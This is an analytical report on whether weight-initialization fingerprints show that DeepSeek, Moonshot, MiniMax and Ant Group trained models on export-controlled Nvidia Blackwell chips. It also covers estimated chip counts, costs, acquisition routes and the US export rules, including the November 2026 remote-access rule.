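Apart from V4-Flash, the set contains four separate initializations at four companies. For the AMD explanation to account for all four, each company would have had to choose an AMD setting that happens to equal a Blackwell chip's SM count. That is conceivable for one company but much less so for four. Even if the explanation is right for one model, its developer would still have used a restricted chip, because the United States also restricts exports of the MI300X to China.

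### Other chips with the same number of threads

Arithmetic rules out many other chips. The smaller count, 303,104, is 37 times 8,192, and the larger one, 311,296, is 19 times 16,384, where both 8,192 and 16,384 are powers of two. If each unit of a chip runs a power-of-two number of threads, such as 1,024 or 2,048, the chip needs a multiple of 37 units to produce the first layout and a multiple of 19 to produce the second. Hopper chips would produce neither layout, because they have 132 units, which is not a multiple of 37 or 19.

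DePue got the GB200 layout with 152 of the MI300X's 304 units, which means that each unit runs 2,048 threads and the complete chip has twice as many threads as the layout requires. Because 304 is a multiple of 19, the complete chip would match the layout if each unit ran 1,024 threads. The AMD explanation would then be much more plausible, because nobody would have had to change any settings.

Partitioning a Hopper chip would not produce the layout either, because it can only reduce the number of SMs, and Hopper's 132 are already too few. Joining two Hopper chips would not work because PyTorch runs each initialization job on a single device. Someone could get 148 SMs by restricting a larger Nvidia data-centre chip, but that chip would have to be at least as new as Blackwell.

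A Chinese chip is harder to rule out. Several Chinese companies make graphics chips that can run PyTorch, and one with the right number of units and threads might leave the same layout if its software also used PyTorch's version of Philox. For V4-Flash, the chip would also have had to reproduce Nvidia's last digits in all 363 cases, which is very unlikely unless its maker had copied Nvidia's calculation exactly. For the other models, the main argument against a Chinese chip is that nobody has named one that fits. The only alternative DePue reports is the specially configured AMD hardware, and there seems to be no published evidence for a Chinese chip.

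### Software that imitates a Blackwell layout

PyTorch sets the number of threads based on the chip's specifications, but a programmer can override that number. A Hopper chip normally fills a large tensor with 1,056 blocks of 256 threads. Modified software could make it use 1,184 blocks, the number for a B200. The extra blocks would wait until the first ones finished, and the weights would have the B200 layout. An ordinary processor could produce the same layout by calculating each position from the formula, as DePue's scripts do.

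This possibility means that the layout does not prove a particular chip was used. But an engineer would need a reason to choose 1,184 or 1,216 blocks, the numbers for 148 and 152 SMs. One reason might be to recreate on Hopper the starting values that a Blackwell chip had generated earlier. The company would then have had access to a Blackwell chip, or at least have copied the work of someone who did. If no Blackwell chip was involved at any stage, the choice of these two numbers would be a strange coincidence.

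A faulty default in a shared software package could affect several companies without anyone choosing a number. But a single fixed default would presumably give every company the same layout, and DePue found two. DeepSeek and Moonshot have each used both layouts in their own models. The fault would also have had to miss the five Chinese companies whose newest readable models still match Hopper.

Forgery is also possible, since a company could write any starting values. But it would have had to plant evidence that it used chips requiring a US licence, in a place where nobody was known to be looking. There is no obvious reason for one company to do this, let alone four. No one appears to have published evidence of either a shared fault or a forgery.

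### Starting weights from another developer

A model keeps the fingerprint of its starting weights even if a different company continues the training. A Chinese company could therefore have downloaded a model that an American developer created on Blackwell, trained it further and released it under a new name. The Blackwell match would be correct, but the chips would have belonged to the American developer.

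Inheriting a fingerprint from another model would require copying that model's weights. Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers, would not transfer a fingerprint, because the new model learns from text and keeps its own starting values.

The size of the models makes wholesale copying of weights unlikely, especially for Kimi K3. Weights fit only a model with the same dimensions, and K3 was the first open model in its size class, so Moonshot had no public model of equal size to continue training. MiniMax's account of how it trained M3 also suggests that M3's weights were new.

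Comparing seeds can also help test whether a model inherited its weights from another. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra matches 152 SMs, so its layout alone would make it a possible source for V4-Pro, K3 or Ling-3.1-flash. If one of them had inherited Nemotron-3 Ultra's weights, DePue's search should have found the same seed in both models. Among the six models, Unemployment Labs reports a shared seed only for K3 and K3.1-Pro. This check can't rule out inheritance from an unpublished model.

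Copying a small part is harder to rule out. A company that adopts another developer's vocabulary might also copy that developer's token table, including its untouched rows, which would then carry the other developer's fingerprint. A researcher could test this by looking for the same seed in other parts of the model, such as the experts, or by comparing the rows with those of older public models. No one has published evidence of such borrowing in any of the six.

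### Hidden traces

Developers can remove or avoid traces of this kind. US officials believed DeepSeek might try to erase evidence of its use of Blackwell chips, according to gentic.news. If DeepSeek did try, it missed V4-Flash's starting values, which remain in hundreds of rows.

The possibility of concealment weakens negative results much more than positive ones. If a company hid its traces, its model would show no readable pattern, and DePue could draw no conclusion from it. But removing a trace would not produce a 49-sigma match with a different chip. The method may become less useful now that DePue has published it, because developers who want to hide their hardware know what to look for.

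### How the six models compare

The table lists the evidence for each model. The last column shows whether the match is a separate finding or repeats another one.

| Model | Layout match | Reproduced on a physical chip | AMD excluded | Separate finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 148 SMs | Yes, on a B300 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 152 SMs | No test reported | No | Yes, though with the same training software as Flash |
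| Kimi K3 | 152 SMs | Yes, on a GB200 | No | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | 152 SMs | No separate test reported | No | No, it starts from K3's weights |
| MiniMax-M3 | 148 SMs | No test reported | No | Yes |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 152 SMs | No test reported | No | Yes |

DePue singles out DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 in his summary as the two models whose matches he confirmed on physical Blackwell chips. The table supports putting these two first, but the evidence is stronger for V4-Flash, the only model that passes every test. K3's reproduction is convincing, but the AMD explanation remains open, and the argument against it depends on what a company would plausibly do with its cluster.

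The ranking also does not apply to DeepSeek V4 as a whole, because the direct evidence puts V4-Pro in the same group as MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash. K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, and Moonshot's tech blog describes it as a post-trained version of K3, so its match is about as secure as K3's but adds little independent evidence.

On X, DePue claimed "conclusive forensic evidence" for all four companies. That description is reasonable for DeepSeek, given the evidence for V4-Flash's starting weights, but too strong for MiniMax and Ant Group, whose matches are only statistical. PC Format's subheading calls the evidence merely circumstantial, which understates the exact match on a B300 for V4-Flash.

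## Were the models trained on Blackwell, and on how many chips?

The companies probably used Blackwell chips to train most of the five models they built from scratch, but no one has published direct evidence. DePue infers this from the models' starting weights, and his chip counts depend on that inference. On 12 November he estimated that each training run used roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, and within four days he raised at least some of those estimates.

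### From the starting weights to the training run

A training program normally creates a model's starting weights on the same machines that train it. Engineers who created the weights elsewhere would have to save them and load them onto the training cluster, usually for no benefit.

Moving the starting values to other chips would not be difficult, though. At 16 bits per weight, Kimi K3's take up about 5.6 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection could transfer in about 75 minutes. Companies also save a model's weights regularly during training so they can resume after a fault, and they can resume on different chips. A company that lost access to a rented cluster or gained a better one could move a half-trained model, and the starting values would not show the move.

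DePue's reading matched the training chips for all 24 models whose developers disclosed their hardware. This is the best general evidence that companies rarely initialize a model on one class of chip and train it on another. If more than about 12 percent of developers did so, a sample of 24 would include at least one such case at least 95 percent of the time.

Even at 12 percent, all five Chinese models would be extremely unlikely to be exceptions if the companies acted independently, but there would be almost an even chance that at least one was. The inference is therefore much safer for the group than for any single model.

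The 24 developers may also be a poor guide to these four companies. Some of them probably had only one class of chip, so they could not switch. They were also willing to name their hardware, whereas a company with restricted chips might divide its work differently or have only a few Blackwell machines alongside a large Hopper cluster. DeepSeek and Moonshot do have a relevant record, since DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 both match Hopper and both companies disclosed using the H800.

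For K3, a July statement by the White House adviser Michael Kratsios also supports the inference. Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The GB300, unlike the B300, has the 152-SM layout that DePue reported in K3 almost four months later. But "likely" suggests that the US government was also inferring what Moonshot used the chips for.

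Owen notes that some training could have taken place on Blackwell and the rest on other chips. Сизов (2026), in *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*, a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's article, describes the patterns as traces of training on Blackwell, but adds that not all of the training necessarily took place on Nvidia chips. That caveat is right, but the patterns come from initialization, not training.

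### Evidence that would settle the question

The simplest evidence would be a statement from the developer, such as DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which gives the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours they ran. Job logs or rental invoices from the training period would be stronger evidence because they would not depend on the company's word.

Outsiders could also test the claim by repeating part of the training. Different chips can add long series of numbers in different orders and round them differently, so their results gradually diverge. If a company released two copies of a model saved partway through training, and the text and software it used between them, a researcher could repeat those steps on Hopper and on Blackwell and see which chip reproduced the later copy. This might work for V4, because DeepSeek designed its training to be bit-for-bit repeatable. But companies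 rarely release intermediate copies and almost never release the training text.

The published weights may contain more evidence. When a company adds a component partway through training, that component has the thread layout of the chip that created it, as in Kimi K2.7-Code. If a late addition to V4-Pro or K3 matched Blackwell, it would show that the company was still using Blackwell at that point, but not which chips it used in between.

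### How DePue estimates the number of chips

Unemployment Labs divides the total computing a model needed by the amount one chip could do during the training run:

chips = (6 × active parameters × training tokens) ÷ (chip speed × 0.35 × length of run)

The 6 is the approximate number of calculations per active parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The 0.35 is the utilization, the share of its maximum speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips in a large cluster run below their maximum speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

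DePue assumes that the runs lasted two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. He also assumes that each model trained entirely on the class of chip that initialized it. If this second assumption is wrong for a model, its Blackwell chip count is wrong even if the other numbers are accurate.

### A check on DeepSeek-V3

DePue tested the formula on DeepSeek-V3, whose developer disclosed the true answer. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

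- **Computing needed:** 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations.
- **Speed of one chip:** an H800 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, and 35 percent of that is about 346 trillion.
- **Length of run:** DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on 2,048 chips, which is about 54 days.
- **Result:** one H800 does about 1.6 × 10^21 calculations in 54 days, so the run needed about 2,030 chips.

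DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. DePue gives 2,000 to 2,500, which corresponds to a run of about 44 to 55 days.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because DeepSeek's own figures imply that V3 reached 34.6 percent of the H800's 16-bit speed. Anyone who enters 35 percent and the real length of the run will therefore get almost exactly the right number. DeepSeek also did most of V3's calculations in eight-bit numbers, which an H800 can handle twice as fast. With the eight-bit speed, the formula gives only about 1,010 chips. The check shows that 35 percent of the 16-bit speed was about right for one model on Hopper, but not that it is right for Blackwell.

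### The calculation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro

V4-Pro is the best of the newer models for estimating a chip count because DeepSeek published both its active parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. With 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, training took about 9.7 × 10^24 calculations, three times as many as V3. A GB200 can do about 2,500 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, so at 35 percent utilization the run would have needed about 2,100 chips for 60 days or 1,400 for 90.

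DePue's best estimate is 2,000 to 2,500 chips, which fits a two-month run but is too high for a three-month one. He may have assumed a lower speed or allowed for work that the formula omits. The same calculation for V4-Flash gives about 650 to 870 chips, also below his best estimate.

DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro without Blackwell. The formula gives about 3,600 to 5,400 H800s for a run of two to three months, roughly two to three times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. A cluster of that size is not implausible, so the model's size alone does not show that DeepSeek needed newer chips.

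### The estimates and their revision

The table gives DePue's figures from 12 November and those that Antipov reported on 16 November. K3.1-Pro has no separate estimate because Moonshot made it from K3.

| Model | Best estimate, 12 November | Range, 12 November | Estimate reported on 16 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | About 3,000 |
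| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | About 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | Not reported |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | Not reported |
| All five | 6,600–9,250 (sum) | 2,600–27,000 (sum) | About 12,000 (7,000–22,000) |

DePue almost certainly revised his estimates, because Antipov could not have got a total of 12,000, or a range of 7,000 to 22,000, by adding up or misreading the numbers in the first version. Emergent was still using the original figures on 13 November. DePue does not appear to have published a reason for the change.

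The estimate for V4-Pro rose by about a third from the middle of the original range. DeepSeek had already disclosed the model's active parameters and training tokens, so DePue probably changed the utilization, the chip speed or the length of the run. For example, lowering the utilization from 35 to 25 percent would raise the 60-day estimate from 2,100 to 3,000 chips.

K3's estimate rose by about 80 percent, so DePue probably also changed something specific to that model, most likely the number of training tokens. This is conjecture, and other combinations of changes would fit equally well.

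The new total has a narrower range than the sum of the original ranges. This is reasonable because DePue is unlikely to have guessed too high for all five models, or too low for all five, by the largest possible amount. But he uses the same utilization figure for every model, so an error in it would push all five estimates in the same direction.

### Which assumptions matter most

Each term in the formula affects the chip count proportionally, so doubling the tokens or halving the utilization doubles the number of chips. The reliability of the estimate therefore depends mainly on how wrong each number could be. The examples below use a 60-day run unless the table gives a different length.

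| Model | Assumptions | Chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion tokens, 35 percent utilization | 2,100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Same, with a 90-day run | 1,400 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Same as the first row, with 25 percent utilization | 3,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 15.5 trillion tokens, as for Kimi K2 | 2,100 |
| Kimi K3 | 33 trillion tokens, as for V4-Pro | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 15 trillion tokens | 500 |
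| MiniMax-M3 | 100 trillion tokens, Kili Technology's figure | 3,400 |

The main uncertainties for the two DeepSeek models are the utilization and the length of the run. The token count matters more for the other three because, according to Emergent, DePue had to estimate it. If Kili Technology is right about M3, DePue's best estimate for that model is too low by a factor of about six, and even the top of his range is too low.

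The estimate for Ling-3.1-flash also seems to depend heavily on an assumed token count. Ling has only slightly more active parameters than M3, yet DePue estimates that it was trained on more than twice as many chips. He must have assumed that Ant Group used far more text than MiniMax, or made some other assumption that raised the estimate.

According to Owen, DePue says he is not confident in these numbers. Antipov writes that the companies have disclosed too little for an exact calculation.

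### Reported deals and supplies

One reported deal is far too small to account for K3's training. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg obtained documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. At eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, which would have needed about two years to do the training that DePue first estimated for K3. The B300's layout also doesn't match K3, although it would match the small Blackwell part of Kimi K2.7-Code.

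For DeepSeek, The Information's December 2025 report put the number of smuggled chips in the "thousands", according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and called the account far-fetched. DePue's first estimates for V4-Flash and V4-Pro total 3,000 to 4,000 chips. That is consistent with "thousands", but almost any number in his ranges would be too.

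A general shortage of restricted chips would not have prevented training runs of this size. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each Blackwell chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the networking and cooling, 12,000 of them would use about 24 megawatts, less than 2 percent of that amount.

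### What the chips would cost

DePue values each chip at roughly $70,000. He based this on a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance's use in Malaysia would cost more than $2.5 billion. Since 36,000 chips would fill exactly 500 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, the price probably covers complete systems rather than bare chips. Black-market buyers might pay a very different price.

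In the first version, DePue estimated that the largest cluster cost $150 million to $200 million and that all five together cost more than half a billion dollars. Emergent gives the $150 million to $200 million as a cost "per lab", which is wrong for the smaller clusters. At $70,000 per chip, MiniMax's 500 to 600 chips would cost about $35 million to $42 million. At the same price, the later estimates imply costs of about $315 million for K3 and $840 million for all five.

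These amounts are the price of buying the clusters, not of training the models. A company can use a cluster for several years, or rent one for only a few months. DePue's formula gives about 3.1 million chip-hours for V4-Pro. At an illustrative rent of $4 per chip-hour, that would cost about $12 million, compared with $140 million to $175 million to buy the chips. DeepSeek estimated V3's training cost the same way, getting about $5.6 million at $2 per H800-hour.

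DePue's cost estimates also cover only the final training runs. They leave out experiments, failed runs, the chips that serve users, electricity and staff. He thinks the companies' total spending on export-controlled chips is probably in the billions of dollars, but his main findings do not include a calculation for this. At his price, $2 billion would buy about 28,600 chips, which is more than the top of his later range for all five runs. If he is right about total spending, the companies would need many more chips than he estimates for training these models.

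## How could the companies have got the chips, and was the law broken?

The companies could have bought smuggled chips, used an intermediary, or rented chips in a data centre abroad. Under the US rules in force when they made the six models, shipping Blackwell chips to China without a licence was illegal, but renting time on them abroad generally was not. Public evidence does not establish which route any of the four companies took, so it is unclear whether anyone broke the law.

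### US rules on Blackwell and the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Blackwell chips have always needed one for China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Unemployment Labs notes that no licence has been reported. The bureau does not normally publish individual licences, so one could exist without the public knowing. But President Trump has said he does not want these chips going to China for now, which makes an unreported licence unlikely.

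In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on some older chips. Until then, officials applied a presumption of denial, meaning they would normally refuse a license application. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance.

The new policy covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000. This figure is a chip's speed in trillions of calculations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it calculates with. An H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit calculations per second and scores about 15,800. A GB200 does about 2,500 trillion and scores about 40,000, so the presumption of denial still applied to Blackwell.

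Even H200s may be shipped to China only if an independent American laboratory tests them first and the shipments don't exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States. Some researchers estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s under this policy, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Chinese companies therefore had a legal way to seek large numbers of Hopper chips in 2026, but that cannot explain the six models, because a model initialized on an H200 would match 132 SMs.

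### How far the rules reached abroad

A Chinese company could not avoid the licence requirement by having a foreign subsidiary buy the chips. Since 17 November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer is located. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that the requirement was still in force, after exporters asked about it.

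There was reason to be unsure what the law required. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw it until November 2026. During that time, a company without Chinese ownership could in practice buy Blackwell chips for a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand without a US licence.

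Such a data centre could then rent the chips to a Chinese customer. The bureau had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. As a result, the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls did not bar data centres until November 2026 from giving remote access to customers in countries where the chips themselves could not be sent without a licence.

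In its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that some activities involving chips for AI training might already require a licence, because access to such chips could help China's military intelligence or support weapons of mass destruction. A rental that was legal for an ordinary commercial model might therefore have been illegal if the provider knew the model was meant for such a use.

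The 2023 rule is also unclear about data centres built for a single Chinese customer. In its May guidance, the bureau refers to chips "for" companies headquartered in China. If a Thai company buys 3,000 Blackwell chips only because a Chinese developer has promised to rent all of them, a prosecutor might argue that the chips were "for" the developer from the start. The Thai company would reply that it owns the chips and sells only computing time, which the bureau had said was not an export.

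### What each route would mean in law

The table applies these rules to the period before 19 November 2026, when the rules on remote access changed. All five initializations happened in that period.

| Route | Position under US rules |
| --- | --- |
| Smuggling chips into China | Illegal without a licence |
| Buying through an intermediary | Illegal without a licence if the real buyer has a Chinese parent, or if the chips go on to China |
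| Renting chips in a data centre abroad | Generally legal if the data centre obtained the chips lawfully |
| Renting smuggled chips inside China | The shipment was illegal, and the renter's position depends partly on what it knew |

If chips were shipped illegally, the most obvious offender is the exporter or the person who moved them, and the AI company may not have broken the law. But US export rules also forbid anyone to buy or use a controlled item that they know was exported illegally, so a developer that knowingly bought smuggled chips would have broken US law too. The United States would have difficulty enforcing that law against a company in China.

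Intermediaries make it hard to tell a legal sale from an illegal one. A chip may pass lawfully from Nvidia to a server maker and then to a company in Singapore, which breaks the law only when it sends the chip to Shanghai. But if a Chinese parent secretly controls the Singapore company, even the sale to Singapore needs a licence.

A single batch of chips can also reach Chinese companies by more than one route. An intermediary might keep some in Malaysia to rent to Chinese customers and ship the rest to China. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee that studies competition with China, found that Chinese companies obtain AI technology through lawful purchases, cloud access and smuggling, and its report treats these as separate findings.

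### Why the fingerprint cannot show the route

A GB200 in Shanghai and a GB200 in Thailand fill a model's tensors with the same starting values if they use the same seed and software. The chip's location and owner do not affect these values, so even a bit-for-bit match, like the one for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, cannot be used to identify either.

The type of chip doesn't reveal the route either. Smugglers could move GB200 and GB300 racks one tray at a time, though they might prefer the much smaller B200 and B300 servers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, once claimed that Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle. The Business Times reports that a GB300 rack, which is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, reached Shanghai.

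Other records could identify the route the chips took. Nvidia or a server maker can use a machine's serial number to look up the first buyer, and customs declarations may show where the machine went next. Rental contracts and a data centre's logs could then connect it to a developer. An investigator would need evidence for every step, because proof that a machine was smuggled does not show which model it trained.

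### DeepSeek

The allegations against DeepSeek involve chips inside China, which would normally have been shipped there illegally. The Information's December 2025 report was about smuggled chips, and Nvidia replied that such smuggling "seems far-fetched".

The US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were in Inner Mongolia, a region in northern China. If that is correct, someone exported them without a licence, unless there is an unreported one. The innocent explanation, that DeepSeek only rented chips abroad, would then not apply to those chips.

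DePue's findings support part of the official's account, since DeepSeek had access to a Blackwell chip when it created V4-Flash and probably when it created V4-Pro. But the findings don't show where the chips were, which matters most legally and which outsiders cannot check.

Both earlier allegations could also rest on a single source. The Information cited unnamed people, and the official's information may have come from the same investigation or even from the article. The allegations should not count as two independent confirmations of smuggling until more is known about their sources.

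### Moonshot AI

The US government alleged, in a July 2026 statement by Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot had acquired GB300 servers and had also used chips in Thailand. These two routes have different legal consequences.

Acquiring the servers would have required a licence wherever they were, because Moonshot's headquarters are in Beijing. If Kratsios is right and no licence existed, whoever supplied the servers broke the rules. But if Moonshot only rented the chips in Thailand from a company that had obtained them lawfully, the 2009 opinion suggests that the arrangement was legal at the time.

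K3's match at 152 SMs is consistent with either part of the allegation, if the chips in Thailand were also GB200s or GB300s. Moonshot could also have used both clusters, for example by training K3 on one and running K3.1-Pro's extra post-training on the other. Press reports that Moonshot "used banned chips" may therefore refer to an illegal purchase, a legal rental, or both.

Moonshot seems to depend heavily on computing power outside China. The Business Times reports that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. This makes rental a realistic explanation for at least some of its Blackwell use, though it does not show that K3 was trained abroad.

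The disputed documents describe Moonshot renting B300 servers inside China, which would be an example of the last route in the table. Even if the documents are genuine, they would not show whether Moonshot knew how the owner had obtained the servers.

### MiniMax and Ant Group

Neither the earlier allegations DePue cites nor the two official statements described above mention MiniMax or Ant Group, so they give no location or chip purchase for either company to check the fingerprints against.

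Rental is at least as plausible as smuggling for both. DePue first estimated that MiniMax-M3 needed only 500 to 600 chips, or about 65 to 75 eight-chip servers, for two to three months. Buying that many smuggled servers for one model would be an expensive way to get computing power that MiniMax could have rented. But a company that expects to train many models, or wants to keep its data at home, might prefer to own the machines.

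Ant Group went from a Hopper match to a Blackwell match within about two months. That would be equally consistent with the company newly renting capacity abroad and with it receiving smuggled chips.

### Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre

The best public evidence that Blackwell systems physically reached China comes from loan documents. The Business Times reported on 27 November that two companies had described Blackwell hardware in loan documents that Bloomberg reviewed. Both companies had installed the hardware at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre in Shanghai.

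One company, Shanghai Shuoyao, used its equipment as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). The lender's filings include the serial number of a GB300 rack. The other, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing company owned by a Shanghai government agency.

Documents like these are more convincing than an anonymous tip because the companies had no reason to advertise contraband. They did have a reason to exaggerate the value of their collateral, but giving a bank an invented serial number would have been risky. At DePue's price of $70,000 per chip, a 72-chip rack costs about $5 million. The larger loan therefore suggests that Shuoyao also pledged other equipment or that these racks cost much more in China.

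The GB200 server shows that a system with the 152-SM layout was in China by late 2025, around the time DeepSeek was probably creating the starting weights for V4. It does not connect DeepSeek or any of the other three companies to the site. One rack would also be far too small for a flagship model. DePue's first estimate for Kimi K3 is equivalent to 28 to 42 full racks.

The data centre has ties to Alice Huang, a businesswoman suspected of spying for Beijing, and to Megaspeed, a data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Nvidia says it stopped supplying Megaspeed in 2025. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). If both are true, Megaspeed probably got the later chips from someone other than Nvidia.

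Press coverage of DePue's report appeared during this controversy, and by 16 November Jensen Huang was no longer Nvidia's chief executive. The fingerprints are separate evidence, though some readers may have taken them as part of the same story. DePue does not report any link between the six models and Megaspeed.

### How large is the supply?

Estimates of the supply measure different things, and none of them counts the Blackwell chips that Chinese AI developers use.

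The largest estimate is from SemiAnalysis, which puts the restricted Nvidia chips in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, 1.5 gigawatts would run 750,000 chips. But the estimate is not limited to Blackwell, and Hopper chips use less power, so 1.5 gigawatts would run more of them.

The Megaspeed figure is more concrete but narrower, because it comes from imports. At $70,000 per chip, $787 million would buy about 11,200 Blackwell chips, close to DePue's later estimate of 12,000 for all five training runs. No one has shown that the two numbers are connected. The imports may have included other products, and an import record does not show who used the chips.

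These figures show that a shortage would not have stopped any of the four companies from getting enough chips. They do not make smuggling more likely than rental, because the legal supply abroad was also large. The Wall Street Journal reported about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance's use in Malaysia, three times DePue's later total.

Demand for Nvidia chips was strong. Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), is that Chinese developers often run finished models on domestic chips but rarely use those chips to pre-train large models. Companies that wanted to train a frontier model therefore had a reason to seek Blackwell chips through any of the routes.

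### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Four days after DePue published, the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) went on public display on 16 November and took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent company. Officials will review applications case by case.

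Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit is 12 million points of total processing performance, added up over all the chips that provide the access. A GB200 scores about 40,000, so about 300 of them reach the limit. All five training runs would have exceeded it on DePue's first best estimates, including the 500 to 600 chips for MiniMax-M3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and M3 might have stayed below it if they used the fewest chips in his ranges, 250 and 200 respectively.

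The rule counts sites together if they are networked to work as a single unit, so a data centre operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a training run over several buildings. The rule also applies when an operator bought its chips for another purpose and later begins renting them to Chinese customers.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to five countries that the bureau considers likely places for diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. If the recipient has an American headquarters or parent, the sender doesn't need a licence but must meet reporting requirements. The licence requirement is aimed at intermediaries, such as an unfamiliar company in Malaysia.

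The new data-centre requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what users see on shopping sites and social media. The exemption could matter to a company like ByteDance, but it would not cover training a general language model such as Kimi K3.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the rule, those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". As of early December, some Chinese developers may therefore still be renting Blackwell chips abroad under arrangements made before the rule.

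### Were the earlier rentals legal?

The new rule would not normally make an earlier rental illegal. The bureau describes it as "a logical extension of existing controls", and the 90-day period gives existing services a way to continue. Both points fit Wiley's view that remote access had generally been allowed.

However, Morrison Foerster write that the bureau also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. The government may therefore argue that some of those arrangements already broke the rules. Its case would be strongest where the data centre had hidden Chinese ownership, or where the supplier knew from the start that a Chinese company would control the chips.

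For K3, such a case would depend on the contracts for the chips in Thailand. An ordinary rental from an independent company would be hard to challenge, but a data centre that existed only to hold chips for Moonshot would be easier to present as a disguised purchase.

### Did DePue's report prompt the rule?

The government probably did not issue the rule in response to DePue, despite the timing. Wiley's alert calls the rule "long-awaited", and a detailed regulation takes much longer than four days to prepare. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang.

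The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around limits on physical shipments. Neither the press release nor the rule's summary mentions DePue or the six models. Renting chips abroad was already a known problem, and the fingerprints could not have shown the government that it was happening.

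Political timing may have mattered more. The administration issued the rule as Trump left on a trip that included meeting Xi Jinping in China, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026).

It is unclear whether DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Ant Group, Nvidia or the Chinese government has responded to DePue's findings. Nvidia's "far-fetched" remark was about smuggling and came almost a year before the report, and Moonshot's denial was about the B300 rental documents, so neither is a reply to the technical evidence. A useful reply would have to address the starting weights, for example by naming the machine that created them and the data centre where it stood.
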